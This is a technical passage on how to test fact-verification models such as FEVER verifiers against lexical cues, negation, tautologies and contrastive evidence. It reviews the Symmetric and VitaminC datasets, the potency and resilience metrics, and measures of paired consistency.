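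This weakness may not show up on natural examples. Naik and colleagues note that baseline models averaged 67% on the MultiNLI development examples that annotators had tagged for antonymy, but did much worse on the artificial antonym set. People who write a contradiction freely usually change other words too, which gives the model more cues.

### Adding a cue without changing the verdict

The added-cue test needs claims whose correct verdict differs from the one the cue points to. Adding "did not" to a REFUTES claim only pushes the verifier towards the right answer. The steps are:

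1. Choose a phrase that ranks high for one verdict in the training claims, such as "only" for REFUTES.
2. Choose claims with a different verdict that the verifier already labels correctly.
3. Insert the phrase so that the correct verdict stays the same, and check the new claim against the evidence.
4. Make a control by inserting a phrase of the same length that has no link to any verdict.
5. Compare the verifier's answers on the two versions.

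*Schindler's List* offers truthful uses of both "only" and "did not":

| Version | Claim | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Schindler's List won seven Academy Awards | SUPPORTS |
| With "only" | Schindler's List won only seven Academy Awards | SUPPORTS |
| Control for "only" | Schindler's List won exactly seven Academy Awards | SUPPORTS |
| With "did not" | Schindler's List did not win twelve Academy Awards | SUPPORTS |
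| Control for "did not" | Schindler's List won fewer than twelve Academy Awards | SUPPORTS |

Each control has the same number of words as its paired version and is true in the same circumstances. "Only seven" and "exactly seven" both mean seven and no more. If the film did not win twelve awards, it won fewer than twelve. If a verifier labels the "exactly" version SUPPORTS and the "only" version REFUTES, neither meaning nor length can explain the difference.

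The control phrase may itself be a cue. Naik and colleagues found that models often labelled entailed sentences containing "more than" or "less than" as contradictions, perhaps because MultiNLI's writers often used these phrases to make contradictions. FEVER's writers could have used "fewer than" in a similar way, so a tester should check its counts in the training data before relying on it.

With $a$ for accuracy on each version, the loss splits into two parts:

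$$\underbrace{a_{\text{original}}-a_{\text{cue}}}_{\text{total loss}} = \underbrace{(a_{\text{original}}-a_{\text{control}})}_{\text{rewording}} + \underbrace{(a_{\text{control}}-a_{\text{cue}})}_{\text{cue}}$$

Only the last term is evidence of a shortcut, and only if the new errors shift toward the verdict the cue predicts. If "did not" changes answers from SUPPORTS to NOT ENOUGH INFO, the verifier may just have trouble processing the sentence.

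The test also works with cues for SUPPORTS. The false claim "Colin Firth was born in 1961" stays false when reworded as "Colin Firth is a person who was born in 1961", which contains the SUPPORTS cue "person who". A control could be "Colin Firth is a man that was born in 1961". A verifier that switches to SUPPORTS only for the "person who" version is using the cue.

Adding words to NOT ENOUGH INFO claims is riskier because it can change the correct verdict. Adding "only" to "Shakira is Canadian" gives "Shakira is only Canadian", which denies that she has any other nationality. A sentence describing her as Colombian refutes the new claim, so the correct verdict becomes REFUTES.

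### Appended tautologies

Writing truthful sentences with "did not" takes time, because each must fit its evidence. Naik and colleagues avoided this by appending a statement that is always true. Joining a hypothesis *h* to a tautology leaves its truth value unchanged:

$$h \wedge \text{True} \equiv h$$

The negation test adds "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in the MultiNLI development set. The word-overlap test adds "and true is true" instead. This phrase contains no negation, but it lowers the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise. The two sets target different weaknesses, but the overlap set also works as a rough control for the negation set. The accuracies below are for genres that appear in the training data.

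| Model | Original | "and true is true" | "and false is not true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked recurrent encoder (Nie and Bansal) | 74.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% |
| Gated-attention encoder | 73.7% | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| Mean-pooling encoder with attention | 71.3% | 53.7% | 49.5% |
| InferSent | 70.3% | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| Simple recurrent baseline | 70.2% | 57.0% | 51.4% |
| Bag-of-words baseline | 63.5% | 53.6% | 43.7% |
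| Average | 70.5% | 53.3% | 47.2% |

The models lost 23 points on average when the tautology contained "not", but they also lost 17 with the control, "and true is true". That leaves about 6 points for the negation, and some of those may be due to the negated tautology being one word longer and containing "false".

The errors also went in an unexpected direction. Naik and colleagues found that the models answered "neutral" more often, but did not label more entailed and neutral examples as contradictions, which would be expected if "not" had triggered the shortcut. The proposed explanation is that the extra words made the hypothesis less similar to the premise. The same would happen in FEVER, where adding "and false is not true" to the Best Picture claim lowers its overlap with the evidence from seven of its nine words to seven of fourteen.

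The models may still have had a negation shortcut. A tautology such as "false is not true" puts "not" at the end of a sentence, far from the main verb, whereas annotators writing contradictions put it next to the verb. A model that had learned the annotators' habit might react to "did not win" and ignore the tautology.

The main objection to the method is its artificial wording. Thorne and Vlachos call "and true is true" logically correct but unlikely to occur in everyday language. People normally assume that a speaker adds words for a reason, so a pointless addition could make a reader look for a hidden meaning.

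Naik and colleagues asked three annotators to label the edited pairs. The annotators agreed with the intended label on 91% of the word-overlap pairs, and on 85% of pairs with "and true is true" added five times to the premise. That is close to normal agreement on MultiNLI, so people can evidently ignore the added words. The paper reports no agreement figure for the negation set.

The human check shows that the labels are right, and a model that understood the sentence should still classify it correctly. It does not show that these failures matter in practice, since people are unlikely to publish a false rumour that ends with "and false is not true". FEVER's standards are another reason to doubt the method. When Thorne and colleagues reviewed their baseline's errors, they classed claims that were themselves tautologies as not meeting the guidelines.

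A model can also easily learn to ignore a fixed phrase. When Naik and colleagues retrained the simple recurrent baseline on data with the negated tautology added, its accuracy on the negation test rose to 68.9%. It fell to 49.0% when they switched to a new tautology, "green is not red", because the model had learned to ignore only the original wording. Truthful uses of "did not" and "only" vary from claim to claim, so a model can't learn to ignore them in this way.

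### Tests on FEVER verifiers

There is less evidence from FEVER itself. FACTEVAL applies 16 kinds of edit to FEVER test claims and leaves the evidence unchanged. All are meant to preserve the verdict, and most imitate typing errors, odd spellings or poor grammar. Mamta and Cocarascu tested a BERT model fine-tuned on FEVER and three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They prompted the language models either with instructions alone (zero-shot) or with instructions and two solved examples per verdict (few-shot).

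Three of the word-level edits relate to cues. One appends "and true is true" to the claim three times, and another repeats the first quarter of the claim at the end. The third turns phrases such as "did not" into contractions such as "didn't", which changes the cue's form without changing the meaning.

| Model | Original | Tautology, three times | Part of claim repeated | Contractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
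| BERT, fine-tuned | 94.01% | 80.26% | 78.81% | 81.36% |
| Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 57.43% | 44.73% | 42.12% | 47.55% |
| Llama 3 8B, few-shot | 66.63% | 41.18% | 58.55% | 63.25% |
| Mistral 7B, zero-shot | 72.73% | 66.51% | 68.48% | 70.32% |
| Mistral 7B, few-shot | 83.82% | 77.51% | 80.00% | 81.87% |
| Gemma 7B, zero-shot | 77.44% | 74.14% | 74.88% | 75.74% |

BERT's 12.65-point drop on contractions is hard to believe as it stands. "Not" occurs in only about 4% of FEVER claims, so contractions probably change few of them. If the edited set contains every test claim, these edits can't have lowered accuracy by more than a few points, and something else in the set-up must have caused most of the drop. If the set contains only claims with contractions, 94.01% is the wrong baseline, because accuracy on those claims may have been lower before the edit.

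The tautology and the repetition change every claim, so those columns are safer to compare. Repeating a few words hurt BERT slightly more than adding a twelve-word tautology, which suggests that BERT has trouble with malformed input in general. In the few-shot setting, however, Llama's accuracy fell by 25 points with the tautology and by 8 with the repetition. Mamta and Cocarascu suggest that the tautology confuses the model about the pattern it picked up from the examples in its prompt.

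Putting edited examples in the prompt did not fix the problem for Mistral. Its accuracy on claims with the tautology fell from 77.51% to 74.55%, and its accuracy on unedited claims also fell.

None of these tests measures the effect of a verdict cue. "And true is true" contains no phrase tied to REFUTES, so it could serve as a control, but FACTEVAL has no matching version with "not" to compare it with. The benchmark's contraction test could show whether a model depends on the exact bigram "did not", but only if the results were split by verdict.

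Atanasova and colleagues (2020), whose work Mamta and Cocarascu describe, published the closest attack to cue insertion on FEVER. They searched for short word sequences that, when added to a claim, would change a RoBERTa verifier's answer from one chosen verdict to another, even with the correct evidence. The search adjusts the added words step by step to lower the model's loss on the wrong verdict. Liu and colleagues report that the attack was particularly effective at turning SUPPORTS into REFUTES, which fits the strong REFUTES cues in FEVER's training claims.

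Atanasova and colleagues, however, searched for words that fool one particular model, while the cue test starts from words that the training data links to a verdict. A sequence found by search may work for reasons unrelated to annotators' habits, or because it changes what the claim means. Running the cue test on the same verifier would show how much the two methods' results overlap.

Antonym swaps have even less coverage. Liu and colleagues count 22 attacks that alter claims at the character or word level. Their examples include changed dates, synonyms, more general terms, contractions and repeated phrases, but not antonyms. FACTEVAL replaces adjectives with synonyms but never with antonyms. HoVer replaces words in claims using BERT's predictions, because people kept reusing a small, fixed vocabulary. However, it does this to build a dataset, and people validated and labelled the results.

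Research has since moved towards other kinds of test. Cen (2026), in *AtomEval*, describes a shift from changing individual words to having language models rewrite whole claims fluently. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, compared nine models on four datasets. The best system on SciFact had a macro-F1 of 0.70 there but 0.31 on social-media claims about climate. Macro-F1 averages a model's performance over the verdicts, so these scores show how models cope with new subjects but not how they respond to particular words.

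The evidence that FEVER verifiers mishandle antonyms therefore comes mostly from NLI. It is strongest for decomposable attention and ESIM, since Glockner and colleagues tested the same designs, although with different training data. It is weaker for BERT and weaker still for large language models, which were trained on far more text that probably included most common antonyms many times. A direct test would take little work. With 400 supported claims and one contradictory swap in each, the standard error on a verifier's accuracy would be at most 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect failures as large as those Glockner and colleagues found.

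## Building pairs in which the claim gives nothing away

Editing claims can still leave cues in a test set, as negating only supported claims did. Schuster and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the evidence as well. In their 2019 Symmetric test set, every claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so the claim alone does not help a model choose between the two verdicts.

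### Four pairs from one

The method starts with a claim and an evidence sentence from FEVER. FEVER's annotators labelled "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" REFUTES because of the sentence "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons". Schuster and colleagues wrote a second pair by hand that has the same verdict but states the contrary facts. The new claim is "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers", and the invented evidence is "He played for the Giants and no other team". They then crossed the two pairs:

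| Claim | Real evidence (Lakers) | Invented evidence (Giants) |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | REFUTES (original pair) | SUPPORTS |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | SUPPORTS | REFUTES |

Every row and every column contains each verdict once. If a word *w* occurs in *k* different claims, those claims make up *k* pairs labelled SUPPORTS and *k* labelled REFUTES:

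$$p(\text{REFUTES}|w) = \frac{k}{k+k} = 0.5$$

The same is true of words in the evidence. No program that reads only the claim can score above 50%, because it gives the same answer both times a claim appears, and at most one of those answers is right. This also applies to a program that knows the facts, since half of the pairs contradict them.

The construction does not balance features that depend on both the claim and the evidence. Another original claim is "Tim Roth is an English actor", with evidence that calls him English, and its counterpart changes "English" to "American" in both sentences. A program that answers SUPPORTS when the nationality words match and REFUTES when they differ gets all four pairs right. A program that looks for "Lakers" in the evidence gets only two of the four Magic Johnson pairs right, because the negation reverses the verdict in one row.

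The contrary fact must rule out the original. The Magic Johnson example needs the words "and no other team" because a player can play for both the Lakers and the Giants. The Tim Roth pairs have no such wording. Someone can be both English and American, so the crossed pairs should be NOT ENOUGH INFO under the rule that FEVER's annotators applied to "Shakira is Canadian", but the Symmetric set labels them REFUTES.

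Schuster and colleagues built the set of 956 pairs from 239 originals, 99 labelled SUPPORTS and 140 labelled REFUTES, which they picked at random from those that NSMN had labelled correctly. Two people then labelled a random sample of 285 pairs, choosing from all three verdicts. They agreed with the intended label 94% of the time, so a perfect verifier might score only about 94%. They reported typos or small grammatical errors in 2% of cases. The set leaves out NOT ENOUGH INFO pairs, which Schuster and colleagues considered easy to generate.

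### Baseline scores

All three verifiers that Schuster and colleagues tested did much worse on the new pairs than on FEVER's SUPPORTS and REFUTES development claims:

| Verifier | FEVER development set | Symmetric set | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% | 23.1 |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% | 24.9 |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | 27.9 |

The Symmetric scores leave out the original pairs. The paper and the notes that Schuster and colleagues published with the data both label that column "generated", and the notes describe three new pairs for each original, or 717 in total. The paper sometimes uses "generated" for the second handwritten pair alone, but 239 pairs cannot produce these scores. NSMN's score of 58.7%, for example, matches 421 right answers out of 717, while 140 out of 239 would be 58.6% and 141 would be 59.0%.

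A verifier that ignores the evidence can score at most 50% on all four pairs together, and at most 33.3% on the three new pairs if it was right about the original. One new pair repeats the original claim with the verdict reversed, so the verifier gets it wrong. The other two share the new claim but have opposite verdicts, so it can get at most one of them right. Schuster and colleagues chose only originals that NSMN had classified correctly, so its 58.7% is at least 25 points above what it could score from the claims alone.

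NSMN got 296 of the new pairs wrong, and ignoring the evidence for a whole group of pairs causes at least two errors. By the same reasoning, it can have ignored the evidence for at most 148 of the 239 groups, or 62%. The true figure may be much lower, since some errors probably have other causes. If these 296 were its only errors, its accuracy over all 956 pairs would be 69.0%.

Choosing original claims that NSMN classified correctly also makes its drop look larger. Those claims are more likely than average to contain cues that point to the correct verdict, and in the crossed pairs the same cues point to the wrong one. The choice makes sense for measuring the drop on the new pairs, as Schuster and colleagues wanted to do, but 81.8% is an average over easy and hard claims.

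The set is also small. If its 717 pairs were independent, the standard error on a score near 58% would be 1.8 points. But the pairs share sentences, and the standard error would be 3.2 points if a verifier always got all three pairs in a group right or all three wrong. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* puts related claims into families and resamples whole families to estimate uncertainty, a method that would also suit the Symmetric set.

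### Replications and the second version

Later teams trained plain BERT on FEVER as a baseline for methods that reduce bias. BERT's scores on the original version of the set are close to the first result. The ± values in the table are standard deviations over five or six training runs.

| Source | FEVER development set | Symmetric set |
|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, published with the data | 85.85% | 57.46% ± 1.6 |
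| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 85.99% | 56.49% |
| Utama and colleagues | 85.8% | 57.9% ± 1.1 |
| Sanh and colleagues | 85.61% | 55.13% ± 1.5 |

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used the set to test the product-of-experts method. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) used it to test a method that makes a model less confident on examples with cues. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) used it to test a method that learns from the errors of a deliberately weak model. All of the baselines fell by 28 to 31 points.

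Schuster and colleagues later released a second version with new cases, split into 708 development pairs and 712 test pairs so that other teams could tune their settings without using the test set. When Utama and colleagues tested plain BERT, it scored 64.4% on the second version, 6.5 points higher than on the first.

The likely reason is that the second version includes the original pairs. Its 712 test pairs can be divided into groups of four but not three. If BERT scored 57.9% on three quarters of the pairs and 85.8%, its FEVER score, on the rest, it would average 64.9%, almost exactly what Utama and colleagues measured. A score on "the Symmetric set" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

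### Invented evidence and remembered facts

Two thirds of the 717 new pairs contain invented evidence, and much of it is false. BERT may have learned from Wikipedia that Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. If it answers REFUTES to "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" when the evidence says he played only for the Giants, it may be relying on that knowledge rather than reacting to "did not". In their conference slides, Schuster and colleagues give "Trevor Griffiths was born on April 4, 1935" as a claim that BERT can judge correctly without evidence, and nothing in its wording suggests a verdict.

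They reply that a claim's truth can change, so a verifier has to follow the evidence even when it conflicts with what the model has learned. For example, their claim about Halep and Wimbledon became false when she won. The slides add a claim whose truth depends on context. In the television series *Friends*, whether Ross cheated on Rachel depends on whether they were on a break. Schmaltz and Beam (2020) take a similar view in *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification* and treat the set as a stand-in for updating the source that a verifier consults.

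A verifier may still use background knowledge to interpret the evidence. One FEVER claim is that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life, and its evidence is that he belonged to a street gang with roots in Los Angeles. To answer REFUTES, a verifier has to use the fact that Los Angeles is not in Cuba.

The reply justifies the labels but doesn't show why a verifier failed. On the Magic Johnson pairs, a verifier gives the same answers whether it relies on memory or on a cue. The answers differ on pairs without a negation, such as those about Tim Roth. The table uses the set's own labels and assumes that a verifier reacting to wording answers SUPPORTS to both claims, because neither contains a REFUTES cue.

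| Claim says | Evidence says | Label | Verifier using memory | Verifier using wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English (real) | SUPPORTS | SUPPORTS | SUPPORTS |
| American | American (invented) | SUPPORTS | REFUTES, wrong | SUPPORTS |
| English | American (invented) | REFUTES | SUPPORTS, wrong | SUPPORTS, wrong |
| American | English (real) | REFUTES | REFUTES | SUPPORTS, wrong |

Each verifier gets one of the three new pairs right, so the total score cannot distinguish them. To tell them apart, a tester would have to report accuracy separately for each kind of pair, which Schuster and colleagues did not do.

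The published scores are some indirect evidence against memory as the main cause. ESIM started from GloVe word vectors and had much less opportunity than BERT to learn facts about particular people, yet it scored only slightly lower (55.9% against 58.3%). Re-weighting the training claims to weaken their cues also raised both models' scores by more than 3 points. Neither result is decisive, because BERT may be better at using evidence and also more reliant on memory. Memory is a more serious rival explanation for large language models, which have learned many more facts.

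### Contrasting evidence from Wikipedia's history

VitaminC, a much larger dataset, gets most of its contrasting evidence from edits that people actually made to Wikipedia. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, collected about 200 million revisions of popular articles, articles they linked to, FEVER's articles and articles on COVID-19. They built the dataset in three steps:

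1. A BERT classifier picked out about 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to change a fact.
2. Trained annotators checked them and kept 107,056, or 35%. The rest were edits such as rewording "stringent" as "drastic".
3. A group of 70 native English speakers wrote two opposing claims for each edit where possible, one supported by the old sentence and refuted by the new one, and one the other way round.

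For example, an edit raised the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany from 349 to 444. The old sentence refutes the claim "There have been more than 400 confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany", and the new one supports it. Annotators were asked to avoid copying exact phrases and values, because copying would make supported claims share more words with their evidence. When an edit only added or removed information, one of its two sentences might neither support nor refute the claim, and the pair of that sentence and the claim was labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO.

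This produced 325,724 pairs. VitaminC also includes 163,180 pairs made from FEVER claims by the Symmetric method, with invented evidence. The objection about remembered facts therefore still applies to a third of the dataset. It applies less to the rest, where both sentences appeared on Wikipedia, although one may be outdated or mistaken. A claim-only classifier scored 50% on the pairs from real edits, the same as always answering SUPPORTS.

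The main experiments used ALBERT, a version of BERT that shares parameters between its layers. These are the results for its largest size:

| Test | Trained on FEVER | Trained on VitaminC | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC, real edits | 58.56% | 88.64% | 88.87% |
| VitaminC, invented evidence | 84.22% | 93.84% | 94.01% |
| FEVER | 96.47% | 75.99% | 96.05% |
| Symmetric set | 87.08% | 94.80% | 94.80% |
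| FEVER claims whose verdict changed with contrasting evidence | 64.59% | 89.57% | 90.94% |

Adding VitaminC to the training data made the verifier far more responsive to changes in the evidence and lowered its FEVER score by less than half a point. The extra data alone does not explain the gain. When Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay kept the training set at 100,000 examples and replaced FEVER pairs with VitaminC pairs, scores on the Symmetric set rose with the share of VitaminC. Some of that improvement may come from training on similar examples, though, since a third of VitaminC was written in the same way as the Symmetric set.

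The 87.08% for ALBERT trained only on FEVER equals 620 right answers out of 712, which suggests that it was measured on the second version of the Symmetric set. It therefore can't be compared with the 58.3% that BERT scored in 2019, but it is far above the 64.4% that Utama and colleagues measured for BERT on the second version. Part of that difference comes from how each team trained its models, since BERT trained on FEVER scored 73.60% in the VitaminC experiments. But ALBERT closed much of the remaining gap without any change to FEVER's biased claims.

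VitaminC is a weaker test of negation than its size suggests. In a sample of 100 claims from the real edits, 48% were about quantities, and about 15% of all the real-edit claims concern COVID-19. A verifier can do well on it by comparing numbers and names accurately. A tester who wanted to measure how a verifier handles "did not" would have to select the claims that contain it and report the verifier's scores on them separately.

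Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay also tried GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, on a handful of examples. With six solved examples in the prompt, it correctly accepted "Cartoon Network is owned by Turner Broadcasting System" when the evidence agreed. When the evidence named the Walt Disney Company as the owner, the model answered "Neither" instead of the correct "False". Its answer changed with the evidence, so it was not simply repeating a memorised fact, but it missed the contradiction. The trial was too small to give a reliable error rate, and GPT-3 is several generations old.

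## Checking the edited claims and scoring the verifier

A score on edited claims means little if the new verdicts are wrong, so Schuster and colleagues had two people relabel part of the Symmetric set. This check is even more necessary when a program edits the claims.

### Why people have to read them

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, searched for single words that change a verifier's verdict when added to a claim. The most effective word for changing SUPPORTS to REFUTES was "only", which cut the verifier's F1 score on supported claims from 0.938 to 0.014 when placed in front of them. "Nothing" and "nobody" were the next most effective. But adding "nothing" to the front of a supported claim may make it false, so some of these "errors" are correct answers.

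A revised search favoured words that kept the claim's meaning, as judged by a second model. Averaged over the ten best words, the verifier's F1 on supported claims rose from 0.060 to 0.702. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because a search with an extra constraint finds weaker attacks. The second model also accepted "never" as the top word, so it cannot replace a human reader.

Human checks of the same method can disagree. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), judges rated edits by TextFooler, a program that swaps words for synonyms to fool a classifier, at 0.91 and 0.86 for similarity of meaning on two datasets, where 1 is "similar" and 0.5 "ambiguous". But in *AdvExpander* (2020), people gave the intended label to only 71.5% of TextFooler's edited question pairs, mostly because of bad synonyms such as "mechanised" in "mechanical engineer". Edits can therefore score high on similarity and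 still change the label. Edits can also add grammatical errors. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), a grammar checker found 39% more errors in edited texts than in the originals.

### Running the check

1. Draw a random sample from each kind of edit.
2. Mix in unedited claims, and hide which claims are edited, the intended verdicts and the verifier's answers.
3. Have two people read each claim with its evidence and mark whether it is grammatical, which verdict is right and whether it follows the task's rules.
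4. Send disagreements to a third person.
5. Report the results for each kind of edit and each original verdict.

A second reader matters because people can disagree on the verdict. Atanasova and colleagues used a language model to write claims around words they had found, then had two people label the claims. The two labelers' agreement on the verdict was only 0.38 on Krippendorff's α, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An expert settled the contested labels.

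Checking the unedited claims too shows how many faults existed before editing. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) similarly counts the grammar errors that an edit introduces separately from the total.

### The errors found in 2019

Thorne and colleagues compared three ways of editing FEVER claims. The first used the hand-written rules behind the negated *Bullitt* claims. The second used SEARs (semantically equivalent adversarial rules), which make small replacements that seem to preserve meaning but change a model's answer. The third swapped nouns and adjectives for WordNet synonyms, then translated the claim into another language and back.

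They checked about 100 claims from each method without knowing which method had produced them. The correctness rate is the share of these claims that were grammatical, correctly labelled and within the task's rules.

Most faulty claims from the hand-written rules came from patterns that matched sentences they were not designed for. For example, one rule turned "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer". In an earlier check by Thorne and Vlachos, 30 of 300 claims failed, 21 of them because a rule used "it" for a person.

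SEARs often replaced "a" with "the", which can turn a sensible claim into nonsense or change its verdict. They also altered quantifiers and deleted "only", as in the *Schindler's List* example.

The synonym method did worst. It picked synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, made grammatical errors and replaced names with pronouns. Using a pronoun breaks FEVER's rules even when the claim's meaning is unchanged, because a system needs the name to search for evidence.

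### Potency and resilience

Thorne and colleagues built the correctness rate into two scores. Potency measures an attack *a* across a set of systems *S*:

$$\text{Potency}(a) = c_a\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\big(1-f_{s,a}\big)$$

Here $c_a$ is the correctness rate and $f_{s,a}$ is system *s*'s FEVER score on the attack's claims, between 0 and 1. Without $c_a$, the formula gives raw potency, the average error. Resilience measures a system *s* across a set of attacks *A*, giving more weight to attacks with more correct claims:

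$$\text{Resilience}(s) = \frac{\sum_{a\in A} c_a\, f_{s,a}}{\sum_{a\in A} c_a}$$

The hand-written rules have a potency of 63.16% × 0.895 = 56.53%. The synonym method caused more errors, but its potency is 65.64% × 0.34 = 22.32%, below the 43.46% for unedited claims.

| Attack | Raw potency | Correctness rate | Potency | Standard error from checking 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.16% | 89.5% | 56.53% | 1.9 points |
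| Unedited claims | 44.79% | 97.0% | 43.46% | 0.8 |
| SEARs, from 9,999 FEVER claims | 57.84% | 62.5% | 36.15% | 2.8 |
| SEARs, from 1,000 FEVER claims | 53.90% | 55.0% | 29.65% | 2.7 |
| SEARs, from film reviews | 47.36% | 50.0% | 23.68% | 2.4 |
| Synonyms and back-translation | 65.64% | 34.0% | 22.32% | 3.1 |

The last column, which is not in the original paper, multiplies raw potency by the standard error of the correctness rate, $\sqrt{c_a(1-c_a)/100}$. The hand-written rules lead by far more than this error, but the order of the bottom three attacks could easily be due to chance. Measuring a correctness rate of 90% to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 400 claims.

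The organisers of the second FEVER competition avoided sampling error by reading every submitted claim. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) reports that they found 82.33% of the claims from a version of the hand-written rules correct. The check of 300 claims found 90% correct, and the gap is too large for sampling error alone. The claims may have differed, or the judges may have been stricter.

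The resilience ranking covers the same six systems as the negation results, and all six are now historical. The middle columns give FEVER scores, before and after editing, on the claims that matched a hand-written rule.

| System | Before | After | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 73.87% | 56.36% | 58.66% |
| NSMN | 68.77% | 48.85% | 51.09% |
| HexaF | 67.37% | 45.25% | 50.06% |
| Athene | 62.76% | 31.53% | 43.98% |
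| ESIM, TF-IDF search | 32.83% | 20.72% | 26.86% |
| Decomposable attention, TF-IDF search | 27.73% | 18.32% | 22.28% |

The systems rank in the same order by resilience as they did on these claims before editing. Papelo was first in both rankings, so its rise from fourth in the 2018 competition is not good evidence that it was sturdier.

### Problems with these scores

Potency includes errors that the systems would have made without the edits. On the claims matching the hand-written rules, the six systems' average error was 44.4% before editing and 63.2% afterwards, so the edits added about 19 points. Because potency includes the earlier errors, unedited claims rank second in a table of attacks.

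Scaling by the correctness rate is also too crude a correction for faulty claims. Thorne and colleagues computed FEVER scores on all the sampled claims, including the faulty ones, and then scaled the result. With the synonym method, about 66% of the claims were faulty and the average error was 65.64%, so in principle every error could have been on a faulty claim. That is unlikely, but it can't be ruled out from the potency score. Dropping the faulty claims before scoring solves the problem but requires reading every claim.

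A single potency figure also combines label-flipping and label-preserving edits. In a similar sample that Thorne and Vlachos drew, about 60% of the claims came from the label-preserving rules. So the potency of the "rule-based attack" probably reflects rewording more than negation.

Because the samples were balanced, a program that always answered NOT ENOUGH INFO would have a FEVER score of 33.3% on each sample and a resilience of 33.3%, higher than both TF-IDF systems. Papelo's tendency to give this answer therefore helped its score.

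Resilience also depends on which attacks the tester includes. Three of the five attacks were versions of SEARs, and together they account for 58% of the weight.

The FEVER score counts a failed search as an error. In the second competition, systems had a FEVER score of 0% on one paraphrase attack with only nine claims, but their average label accuracy was 43%.

Potency did not become a standard. In 2025, Liu and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked a universal evaluation framework with agreed models, metrics and limits on edit size.

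### Scoring each claim with its edited version

A paired test matches each original claim with its edited version. The simplest measure is the verifier's accuracy before and after the edits. Another is consistency, the share of pairs in which both verdicts are right. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) applies the same all-or-nothing rule to larger groups of similar examples.

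Of the four idealised verifiers from the negation test, the one that overlooks "not" would have a consistency of 0%, and the one that reads both the evidence and the negation would have 100%. The other two, which answer REFUTES to any negated claim, would both have 50%, because they would be consistent on every originally SUPPORTS pair and on no originally REFUTES pair. These two can be distinguished only by their accuracy on the original claims.

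Consistency is also limited by accuracy. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, show that with *n* pairs and *a* right answers out of 2*n*, the number of fully correct pairs *c* must satisfy

$$\max(0,\,a-n)\;\le\; c\;\le\;\lfloor a/2\rfloor$$

They then ask how likely each value of *c* would be if the right answers were scattered at random over the claims:

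$$P(c\,|\,a)=\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{\,a-2c}\Big/\binom{2n}{a}$$

Relative consistency is the probability of getting *c* or fewer fully correct pairs if a model's right answers were scattered at random. In an example with 100 pairs, a model with 130 right answers and 45 correct pairs has a relative consistency of 93.0%, while one with 150 right answers and 55 correct pairs has 37.1%. The second model is better overall, but it gets slightly fewer correct pairs than the roughly 56 expected from random scattering, while the first gets more than its expected 42 or so.

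CondaQA is a set of reading-comprehension questions about negated text. When each question was paired with a version whose text had the negation removed, the large UnifiedQA-v2 model had 67.09% accuracy but a relative consistency of only 10%. The larger 3B version had 76.79% accuracy and 89% relative consistency. A model that overlooks negation should have very low relative consistency, because it gives both versions the same answer and gets one of them wrong.

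A high value is less reassuring, because the verifier that looks only for a negation gets the maximum possible consistency for its accuracy without reading any evidence. The calculation also assumes that all claims are equally difficult, which is rarely true.

Another option is to count only the claims that the model got right before the edit. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) measures how often models change an originally correct answer when a prompt gains a negation, and finds rates between 28.9% and 62.6%. In fact verification, a changed answer can still be wrong, as when a model switches from SUPPORTS to NOT ENOUGH INFO but the correct label is REFUTES. A better figure is the share of claims labeled correctly before the edit that the model also labels correctly after it, which equals consistency divided by accuracy on the original claims.

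Results for current models should be split by original verdict, just as they should for older models. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) edited the numbers in real-world claims and separately scored those that stayed true, became false or stayed false. GPT-5.4 Pro was right on 78.12% of the original true claims and on 73.96% of the versions that the edits made false. When the edit was a random new number, accuracy rose to 90.14%. A model that leans towards "false" would show such a rise, and one that always answered "false" would go from 0% to 100%. None of the edits makes a false claim true, so the label-flipping test has no counterpart to the negated REFUTES claims.

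The average also depends heavily on one debatable label. One kind of edit replaces the number in a claim with "#" symbols and labels the claim false, but GPT-5.4 Pro gave that label only 17.00% of the time. Under FEVER's rules, a claim with its number missing would more naturally be labeled NOT ENOUGH INFO or fail the guidelines. Without those claims, GPT-5.4 Pro's average would be about 87%.

### Chance levels

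If the claims are balanced, chance accuracy is 50% with two verdicts and 33.3% with three. The correct verdict on a negated claim is one of two, but the verifier can usually choose among three, so chance accuracy depends on how it guesses. The table compares label-flipping pairs, which contain only SUPPORTS and REFUTES, with label-preserving pairs balanced over all three verdicts.

| Strategy | Flipping: accuracy | Flipping: both right | Preserving: accuracy | Preserving: both right |
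|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess between SUPPORTS and REFUTES | 50% | 25% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Guess among all three | 33.3% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
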